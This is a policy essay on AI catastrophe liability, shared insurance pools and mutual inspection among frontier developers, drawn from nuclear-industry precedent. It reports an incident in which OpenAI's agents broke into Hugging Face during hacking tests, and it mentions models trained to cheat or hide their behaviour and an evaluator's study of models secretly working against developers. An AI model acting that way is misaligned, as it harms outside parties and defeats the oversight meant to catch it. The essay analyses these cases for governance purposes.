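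A good formula for dividing liability could make a safety measure pay for itself, even if the developers don't monitor one another. Suppose each of the five developers has a 1% yearly chance of causing the $100 billion catastrophe, and one of them adopts the safety measure from the first section, which costs $300 million a year and halves its own risk. It saves an average of $100 million a year on its own liability. If the formula also accounts for its lower risk, its share of a rival's $80 billion falls from a quarter to a seventh, because it now counts for half as much as each of the three other payers. That saves it $8.6 billion after any rival's catastrophe, and with a 4% yearly chance of one, the saving averages about $343 million a year. The two savings total about $443 million a year, more than the measure costs.

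But Friedman's inputs reflect a developer's size and are a poor guide to how careful it is. If a developer adopted the measure without shrinking, its share would still be a quarter. It would save only the $100 million, so it would skip the measure as before. Parameter count is also an odd choice because Friedman himself uses a rule based on it as an example of how regulation goes out of date, as new designs may make smaller models dangerous. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter account by Friedman, mentions only computing power and revenue.

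Friedman thinks developers know more than regulators and can act faster, so he would let them choose their own methods, such as agreements on safety practices and outside audits, instead of having the statute create an inspector. They would get an antitrust exemption if they needed one. They could also form a mutual to insure themselves against the new charges. Many of the largest American law firms insure themselves this way against malpractice claims, although they compete with one another and could buy commercial cover. An AI mutual might offer basic cover to members that meet a minimum safety standard and more to those that go further.

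### Trout: one insurer for a few developers

Trout would require only the few developers at the very frontier to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of coverage. The policy would have to cover the disasters that insurers usually exclude, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological weapons attack, and the insurer would need a high financial strength rating.

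Trout would also bar developers from using captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. He expects that the largest companies would otherwise use them, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. A captive has little independence from its parent and no reason to pay for safety research that would mostly help its parent's rivals. If the largest companies insured themselves this way, smaller developers would have nobody to share the risk with.

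Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer frontier AI developers up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with about 0.22% for a site with one nuclear reactor. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He therefore wants policymakers to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. The state makes insurers cover a risk together in such an association. Trout expects it to charge more than a mutual and spend less on preventing accidents, because a mutual returns its surplus to members and could borrow their engineers, as INPO does with reactor owners.

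A $2 billion policy would hardly help the victims of a $100 billion disaster, who would collect $22 billion instead of $20 billion. Trout accepts this because he doesn't think judgment-proofness is the industry's main problem. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He blames the race for market share, safety research that competitors can copy, and young companies whose founders underestimate rare disasters. An insurer is not in that race and does not profit from underestimating risk. Trout's guess is only an intuition, but it is a problem for Friedman too, because the possibility of having to pay for another company's accident seems even less likely to change the executives' behavior.

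### Stetler and CSIS: the government on top

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers of coverage. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure catastrophic losses. He draws on American programmes for nuclear power, terrorism, crops, floods and medical malpractice.

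The pool would cover recurring losses, which ordinary insurers can price most easily because past losses provide data. Developers would have a reason to check one another for routine faults. But the federal tier would take most of the loss if a member caused a $100 billion catastrophe, so other members would have little financial reason to look for the dangers that worry people most.

A CSIS paper by Gregory Allen recommends that Congress prepare a backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million. The industry would fund the next layer, in the low tens of billions of dollars, through assessments after a loss, and federal money would come last. Allen takes the amounts from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which calls the proportions in its own sketch illustrative. Its 37 authors include insurers, academics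 and individual employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Allen wants Congress to commit money only after there is a national database of AI incidents and a map of which losses insurers have stopped covering, because nobody can sensibly size a backstop without them. He also wants the statute to define which model failures count and who certifies them. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck spent years fighting its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of cover. They settled in January 2024, a day before the case was due in New Jersey's highest court.

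Allen says the backstop will cost nothing if the private market grows enough that it never pays out. That seems too generous, because a promise of federal money can make companies and insurers less careful even in years when it pays nothing, and Allen cites evidence that the federal terrorism programme has done so. Making the industry pay first reduces the problem, but a developer would still expect taxpayers to pay for the worst cases.

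The argument for a backstop rests more on limiting a disaster's damage to the wider economy than on compensating victims. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which lives and property account for only $56 billion. Fear caused much of the rest, and insurers added to the losses by withdrawing terrorism cover, which stopped construction projects whose lenders required it. Trout and colleagues think an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if insurers reacted the same way. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) ranks a federal backstop highest for capacity but lowest for near-term prospects, since no AI disaster has yet forced Congress to act.

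The table compares the four proposals. Stetler's abstract and Allen's outline leave out the details marked with a dash.

| Choice | Friedman | Trout | Stetler | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When developers pay | After a loss | Before, as premiums | Before, for the private tier; pool — | After a loss, for the industry layer |
| What activates the cover | Exhaustion of the responsible firm, by default | A covered catastrophe | A recurring, non-catastrophic loss | Losses above about $500m |
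| How shares are set | By a riskiness formula | Premiums based on risk, as far as the insurer can judge it | — | — |
| Cap | None named; all damages above the trigger | Policy limit, about $2bn or more | Catastrophes pass to federal reinsurance | Low tens of billions, then federal money |
| Who governs | Developers, through their own agreements | A mutual's board or a joint underwriting association | The industry runs the pool | A federal official certifies the event |
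| Liability rule underneath | Any rule that courts enforce effectively | No-fault, ideally with one liable party | — | — |

None of these would make developers pay in full for a disaster larger than the whole industry. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. For losses on that scale, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on risk estimates from a survey of experts. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. The fees would help fund safety research. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would instead have courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Trout objects that juries would guess those amounts erratically, but they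 would at least have a real accident to consider, while the survey would rely on guesses about events that have never happened.

### Should the responsible developer go broke first?

Friedman's default is an exhaustion threshold, under which the other developers owe nothing until the responsible one has paid all it can. This preserves whatever reason a developer already has to be careful. Suppose its model might cause $20 billion of harm, which is the most it could pay. A measure that cuts the yearly chance of that harm from 1% to 0.5% saves it $100 million a year on average. If the pool took over after the first $5 billion, the measure would save it only $25 million.

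Yet Friedman doubts that exhaustion is always wise. The failing developer might be close to a breakthrough in safety, or its staff and models might end up with a more reckless company or a foreign rival. He suggests other triggers, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the firm can pay, or a decision by a public authority. He would also allow exceptions to exhaustion in unusual cases.

Companies could abuse such exceptions if they knew about them in advance. A developer that believes it is indispensable would expect to be rescued, and the developers most convinced of their importance to safety may not be the most careful.

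Bankruptcy also doesn't have to close a laboratory. American courts can wipe out a company's shareholders while the business keeps running under new owners, which would punish the people who profited from the risk and keep the safety work going. The weak point is that researchers could leave for a rival within days, because California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses.

Friedman's best alternative is probably a loan, in which the pool would pay victims early and the responsible developer would repay its peers over time. If the developer repays the full $15 billion above a $5 billion trigger, it again bears the whole $20 billion, but later, and it stays in business. Its peers risk not being repaid, which gives them another reason to care how the developer is run.

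Whether a judgment exhausts a member's assets also determines who subsidises whom. Trout points out that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so a $20 billion judgment would not exhaust any of them, though it could well have bankrupted many of the start-ups. Under Friedman's default, the richest members would rarely need the pool's help but would often pay the most into it, because their computing power and revenue would give them the largest shares. That is unwelcome for them, but it gives them a reason to monitor the members with the least money.

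### A bill now or a bill later

Friedman expects the prospect of a charge to change how developers behave. Trout objects to such charges, arguing that companies downplay costs they may never have to pay, whereas they must pay a premium this year.

In the earlier example, each of five developers has a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that leaves $80 billion unpaid. If the other four split that bill equally, each developer faces a 4% yearly chance of owing $20 billion, or $800 million a year on average. In 96 years out of 100 it would pay nothing. An executive who thinks the risk is a tenth as large would put the average yearly cost at $80 million, and one who expects to leave within three years might ignore it. If developers instead paid a yearly premium of $800 million, the expense would appear in their accounts whatever their executives believed.

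Trout is probably right about the psychology, but his insurer has much less at stake than Friedman's four peers. With a $2 billion policy, a safety measure that halves a 1% risk saves the insurer $10 million a year, while it saves the peers $400 million between them. The insurer's advantage is that, unlike the peers, it can't leave the work to others, for the reasons given in the earlier section on peer monitoring.

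The historical evidence doesn't settle the dispute. New York's banks paid in advance and Indiana's paid only after a failure, but Indiana also had a board that could close a careless member, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of when banks pay.

The two ideas could also be combined. Friedman says his pool could sit above any catastrophe insurance that becomes available, and Trout's 2026 report lists both a developers' mutual and shared residual liability among its options. The mutual would supply inspectors and the pool would give members a large financial stake, provided that members gave the mutual enough authority to act on what the inspectors found.

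### The warning from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, think insurers are unlikely to make AI safer. They base this on cyber insurance. As Trout describes their argument, insurers struggle to judge how risky a company's technology is, so they base premiums mostly on things that are easy to check, such as the company's size and sector. A company that improves its security may therefore save little on premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to fill AI policies with exclusions.

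Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, also concedes that after some cyberattacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This lowers the insurer's costs but leaves the company without findings that could help it prevent another attack.

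He replies that insurers have tools besides price. Cyber insurers now commonly require controls such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, and scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. An AI insurer could test a model directly, which is far cheaper than testing a reactor to destruction. Even a crude premium that rises with a developer's scale would discourage reckless expansion.

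Trout also argues that insurers can price rare disasters when they take them seriously. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The estimate in a government study had been once in 20,000 years. But reactors change slowly, and an AI insurer would have to estimate the risk of a new model every few months.

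Trout's weakest evidence is that cyber insurance is profitable, which shows that premiums exceed claims but not that clients have become safer. Allen is closer to the sceptics and concludes that the cyber market matured without the means to verify clients' security. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents, which Trout also supports.

Their criticism applies most to a general insurer that sells small policies to many AI companies, an arrangement Trout also thinks would achieve little. It applies less to a mutual that covers five developers and employs engineers who have built frontier models. Friedman's pool avoids the problem of an ignorant insurer, but developers that must pay for one another's accidents have the same reason as insurers to spend money on lawyers.

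### If courts rarely find developers liable

Every proposal that charges developers for harm to others depends on victims winning in court, or on a law that makes going to court unnecessary. Friedman acknowledges this. His pool pays only what a court has already ordered the responsible developer to pay, so if that developer owes nothing, its rivals owe nothing either.

The savings from monitoring fall in proportion to the chance that courts hold the responsible developer liable. In the earlier example, an inspection costing $40 million saved four peers $25 million a year each, assuming courts always held the responsible developer liable. If victims won only one case in ten, each peer would save $2.5 million and the four together $10 million, so even a perfectly coordinated group would refuse to pay for the inspection. In comments on a California report, *Draft Report of the Joint California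 Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) make the same point about insurance, since a company that doesn't expect to be liable has little to insure.

Victims could easily lose a negligence case, because they must usually show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the evidence about how it designed and trained the model is inside the company. A short briefing by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, calls this an impossible burden. According to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, courts will also probably ask only whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all. Courts take a similarly narrow approach to car crashes, asking whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding.

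Under strict liability, a developer would owe damages for a catastrophe its model caused, however careful it had been. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and impose this rule. Similarly, under Price-Anderson, reactor owners give up most of their defences after a severe release of radiation. A legislature that copied only Price-Anderson's pool would omit this waiver of defences, which makes claims succeed.

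Trout prefers a no-fault rule partly because of how insurers behave under negligence. Courts tend to judge a company against the normal practice of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore limit claims by keeping normal practice unchanged, and safety research might cost it money by raising the standard. Under strict liability, the only way to reduce claims is to reduce harm. He cites workers' compensation, which from the 1910s made American employers liable for injuries regardless of fault. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and he gives insurers' safety engineers much of the credit, though machinery and working conditions also changed a great deal in those years for other reasons.

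The same reasoning applies to a pool under negligence law, though Friedman doesn't discuss this in his Lawfare article. Engineers at rival developers are best able to tell a court what careful practice looked like. Under a pool, their employers would lose billions if their testimony persuaded the court that the defendant was negligent. Strict liability would remove the need for testimony about fault, but victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

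## Can rival AI developers inspect one another?

Shared liability gives developers a reason to inspect one another, but inspectors can find only what a developer lets them see. The most useful evidence is often information that competitors especially want.

### What an inspector needs to see

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. A rival that examined only OpenAI's released products would have had little chance of foreseeing this. It would have needed to know how OpenAI isolated the test, what the agents were writing to one another, and whether earlier tests had produced near misses. The table lists four kinds of evidence an inspector would want.

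| Evidence | What an inspector could find | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Rewards that teach a model to cheat or to hide what it is doing | The methods, data and computing power behind a better model |
| Internal deployment | Staff giving an unreleased model more access than its test results justify | What the next product can do and when it will arrive |
| Security | Weak protection against theft of a model's parameters | How to steal them |
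| Incident logs | Near misses that the company hasn't published | Embarrassing facts to show to customers |

Developers guard much of this information even from people they trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers, who said the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. The two sides then argue about what the evaluators may publish.

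Reactor owners had much less to hide from one another than AI developers do. Most were regional monopolies in 1979. Households in Detroit couldn't switch to Philadelphia Electric, so Detroit Edison lost nothing by explaining a better maintenance routine to that company's engineers. The owners also ran similar machines, so a lesson about a stuck valve at one plant applied directly at another. INPO's inspections continued after wholesale electricity markets brought more competition. But reactors are cheap to run and can usually sell everything they produce, so a well-run reactor takes little business from its neighbours, whereas an AI developer with a better model takes customers from its rivals.

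In the earlier example of a five-developer pool, an inspection costs $40 million a year and saves the other four members $100 million between them. If the inspectors work for rivals, one of them might take a training method back to their employer. If the chance of this is 10% a year and the method is worth $600 million to the inspected developer, that developer would expect to lose $60 million a year, which is more than the inspection costs. The pool as a whole would lose less, because the rivals would gain part of what the developer lost, but the developer would still have good reason to keep their inspectors out.

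Borrowing inspectors from the members, as INPO does, would make this worse. An AI engineer who spent two years inside rival laboratories would be far more valuable to her employer afterwards, because she couldn't forget what she had seen. A shared inspection body with permanent staff would be safer but hard to recruit for, because most people who know how to train a frontier model work for the developers.

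### What developers have shared so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. The Forum's *Our purpose* describes it as a way for companies to discuss and act on safety together. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

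The agreement could spread the kind of warning that never reached other reactor owners after the 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. But each member decides what to report, and the forum does not send anyone to members' offices to check for omissions.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, which is the closest that rivals have come to inspecting one another. Both relaxed some of the safeguards that would have blocked the tests, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more willing than its own to help with misuse, including planning attacks, while OpenAI's o3 model behaved about as well as Anthropic's or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning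 models answered more often but made more mistakes.

So two direct competitors can test each other and publish unflattering results, including about themselves. But they worked through the API that paying customers use, so neither saw the other's training runs, security or incident logs. The access was also fragile. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said safety testing could continue.

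Outsiders got much further after the Hugging Face incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports on it in August 2026. METR's investigation covered the agents' reasoning and how they worked together, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's internal records. This shows that a developer can let outside experts investigate a serious failure. It's weaker evidence that a developer would do so if no outsider knew about the failure, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

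OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the stated reason was improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may discourage other staff from speaking openly to outsiders.

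### Evaluators inside the companies

Reactor owners founded INPO within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, their industry's worst. Trout writes that AI developers have too little reason to solve some problems on their own, including the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to every developer's reputation. The Hugging Face incident did far less harm than such an accident would, but it seems to have affected at least one company much as Three Mile Island affected reactor owners. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and committed Anthropic, which he runs, to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, the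 incident was one of two developments that changed Amodei's mind.

Ball also quotes Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's long published reports on its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded evaluator can check what the company left out.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR, an outside evaluator, had started work at the company. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less access and independence. SecureBio,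 a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR has already shown that it will criticise Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. After seeing unpublished Anthropic material, METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim.

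Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. But six evaluators who stayed all year would spend nearly 300 person-weeks, far more than INPO spends on each site. INPO sends about 20 people for five or six weeks every two years, or about 55 person-weeks a year. Krell's worry makes more sense as a point about pace, because a reactor changes little between inspections, while a developer may train several new models.

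OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16 it signed agreements with four organisations, and Mowshowitz describes the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It had asked for a broader survey that would include internal incidents.
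- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because the access is temporary and limited, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, says nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised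 far more. OpenAI describes this as a first phase and says its procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

Independent evaluators such as METR solve part of the trade-secret problem because they don't sell competing models. But METR would owe nothing if Anthropic caused a catastrophe, so it has less financial reason to persist with an inspection than a member of a pool would. A pool could hire an evaluator as its common inspector and have it report to every member. The members would then have to decide how much of each report their rivals could read, and the redacted parts might be the ones they needed to judge their own exposure.

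### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that those controls work, outside audits and board oversight.

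The companies added deadlines to the accord in December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

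These dates make it easier to see which companies have kept their promises. But each company hires its own auditor, and its own board judges the result. The accord has no provision for signatories to examine one another, and a company that ignored it would break no law.

Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to permit some independent testing under a November declaration known as the Paris call. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

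### The planned Standards Authority

The closest AI equivalent to INPO is still a plan. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He argued that industry would have to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need world-class staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

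The model for mutual inspection is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by American brokers. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

The AI version would lack that oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that the three companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the tentative name and more detail, though her outlet had not independently verified the report. The body would set standards for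 testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided.

None of those tasks involves members testing one another's models. Certified auditors would presumably test them, as accountants audit competing companies. That would protect trade secrets better than INPO's method, but the developers' own engineers, who know most about what can go wrong, would mainly help write the standards.

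The authority had apparently not opened by early December 2026. One aggregator reported a formal launch, but no established outlet confirmed it. On December 2, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a body like FINRA among the ideas that policymakers and commentators had suggested.

### How close any of this comes to INPO

| Arrangement | Access | Grades that peers see | Sanction | Regulator behind it |
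|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | On site every two years | 1 to 5, shown to all chief executives | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, a warning to the regulator | NRC, which can close a plant |
| Frontier Model Forum | What members choose to report | None | None announced | None |
| 2025 cross-tests | Released models | None, though both published results | Bad publicity | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | None, though METR publishes findings | Bad publicity | None |
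| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, data and staff | None; some findings published | Bad publicity | None |
| White House accord | Whatever each company gives its auditor | None | None in law | Officials who can ask about progress |
| Planned authority | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None planned |

METR's access at Anthropic compares well with INPO's, and its findings reach the public, which INPO's never do. But METR has no equivalent of INPO's grades, which make it possible to compare companies. It works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but under different terms and with different questions, so its findings can't easily be used to rank them. Ranking might even penalize more open companies, since a company that lets evaluators see more will probably have more faults to explain.

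The last column may matter most. When managers at Peach Bottom resisted INPO, the NRC eventually closed the plant. No federal regulator can routinely do the same to an AI developer. Some states have rules. Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that, since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Australia announced in November that it would require independent evaluation by law, with a new regulator and significant penalties, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there was no draft law yet.

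### Who grades whom, and who writes the rules

Critics object that the companies are still grading themselves. Reuters reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Anthropic seems to accept the point, since The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that it has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators. Outsiders also can't check some of the companies' largest claims. When Anthropic said in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that Anthropic was the only source for both the original date and the delay. An embedded evaluator could confirm or refute the delay if its contract let it publish what it found.

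Drawing on financial regulation, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead.

A second complaint is about who writes the rules. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that a large company can absorb the fixed costs and a small one can't, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). A $40 million inspection would be a minor expense for a company with $131 billion on hand, but a start-up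 that had raised $100 million might not survive two of them. Charging by size, as INPO does, would address much of this objection. So would limiting the rules to the few companies at the frontier, although Axios notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

The companies can fairly reply that they didn't choose to do without a regulator. Stan reports that they first wanted federal oversight, and that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On November 30, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation on audits and embedded evaluators, and suggested letting the government block unsafe models. Industry control didn't make INPO useless, since INPO still gave failing grades.

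INPO's inspections were compulsory in practice, because a utility that resisted them risked trouble with both its insurer and the NRC. A developer that shut out the Standards Authority would currently risk only bad publicity. A liability pool could supply a stronger penalty if the law required developers to carry its cover and let the pool withdraw that cover from a member that kept inspectors out.

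## Should safety ratings set premiums and regulatory treatment?

A pool would rarely expel a member because the penalty is so drastic. Ratings allow smaller penalties. A member with a poor grade could pay a higher premium or face more inspections, and one with a good grade could pay less. Nuclear insurers already do this on a small scale, and several lawmakers want to reward AI developers that pass a safety assessment. But larger rewards for good grades also give firms more reason to obtain them dishonestly.

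### How nuclear insurers use ratings

The size of NEIL's discount for plants with top INPO grades doesn't seem to be public. The grades now probably run from 1 to 4, since Bradshaw (2021), a union representative at one plant, told members that their plant had a 2 on that scale, with hopes of a 1.

American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to the public, uses its own assessment of each reactor to set premiums. Its underwriters consider the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history, according to the draft NRC report attached by Hanson. Operating history includes radioactive releases, abnormal events and the plant's record with the regulator. The underwriters compare each reactor's history with that of all the reactors they insure, then apply a credit or a charge to the premium. The industry calls this adjustment the engineering rating factor.

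The adjustment probably affects the premium much less than the plant's size and location, which an owner can't change once the plant is built. In 2019 the average premium for a site with one reactor was $987,000. A hypothetical 10% credit for a good record would save the owner about $99,000 a year. Other charges were the same for every reactor, whatever its record. That year they included $67,000 for cover against claims by workers and $30,000 towards the cost of running the second layer.

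A larger sum depends on how the whole industry performs. American Nuclear Insurers refunds up to 75% of premiums if the industry's past claims have been low, which could return $740,000 of that $987,000. One careless owner can therefore reduce every other owner's refund. The owners' mutual, NEIL, also stands to lose money if an accident harms the public. In 2019 it reinsured 27.1% of each American Nuclear Insurers policy, or about $122 million of a $450 million limit. This gives NEIL a reason to care about grades in addition to the damage an accident would do to its members' own plants.

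### What a better grade is worth

Under NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001), the South Texas nuclear plant paid a premium of $1,323,600 for a year's cover, and NEIL could charge it a retrospective premium of up to five times that amount, $6,618,000. Because the cap on the retrospective premium is a multiple of the annual premium, a discount for a good grade would lower both. The table applies an invented scale of discounts and surcharges to that policy.

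| Grade | Adjustment | Yearly premium | Maximum retrospective premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10% | $1.19m | $5.96m |
| 2 | None | $1.32m | $6.62m |
| 3 | +10% | $1.46m | $7.28m |
| 4 | +25% | $1.65m | $8.27m |

Moving from a 2 to a 1 saves the plant $132,000 a year in premiums. If NEIL collected the full retrospective premium in one year out of 50, the lower maximum retrospective premium would save another $13,000 a year on average. If earning the better grade took four more engineers at a total of $600,000 a year, the two savings would cover about a quarter of that.

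A plant might hire the engineers even without the discount. At the prices used earlier, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $840,000 a day above its variable costs, so preventing one day of unplanned shutdown would pay for them. The discount, worth about four hours of output, might draw a chief executive's attention to the grade, but it is too small to change an expensive decision.

The threat of losing cover is a stronger incentive than the discount. The NRC requires owners to insure their on-site costs, so a plant that lost its cover might have to shut. A 1% yearly chance of a 90-day shutdown costs the owner an average of $756,000 a year, five times the value of the discount. This may be why NEIL's rule tying cover to INPO membership seems to matter more than its premiums.

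The same calculation applies to AI developers, with larger numbers. A developer that buys $300 million of cover at 8% of the limit, the middle of the range insurers quoted to Trout, pays $24 million a year, so a 10% discount saves it $2.4 million. That would pay for better incident logs or an extra round of testing. The discount would hardly affect the decision about the safety measure in the first section, which cost $300 million a year and saved the developer $100 million on its own liability.

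To close that $200 million gap, the premium would have to fall by $200 million when the measure halved the risk. With a premium of 8% of the policy limit, this would require a $5 billion policy, about ten times the size at which Trout expects the private market to fail, and an insurer able to tell that the risk had halved. Premium discounts can therefore encourage cheap precautions, but expensive ones require developers to have more money at stake, such as a share of the losses from a rival's catastrophe, with the share depending on the developer's own safety grade.

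### What the regulator does with INPO's findings

The NRC gives INPO's plant grades almost no direct legal effect, and seems to do so deliberately. NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO isn't legally binding, but it describes how the two organisations intend to work:

- INPO expects its members to let NRC inspectors read their evaluation reports at the plant, and NRC managers can read the reports at INPO's offices in Atlanta.
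- NRC staff can observe INPO evaluations if the plant's owner agrees.
- The NRC intends to avoid inspections that duplicate INPO's, provided that INPO's programme keeps working and the NRC can review it effectively.
- The NRC will pursue INPO's findings itself only for significant safety problems that it has no other reasonable way to resolve.

When a utility discovers through an INPO evaluation that it has broken a rule, the NRC treats the violation as one the utility found itself. NRC policy is generally more lenient about those than about violations its own inspectors find, so a utility risks little with the regulator by being frank with INPO. The two organisations replaced the text describing this arrangement in December 2022, so some terms may have changed. The newer version governed the annual meeting that NRC (2026) scheduled for August 26.

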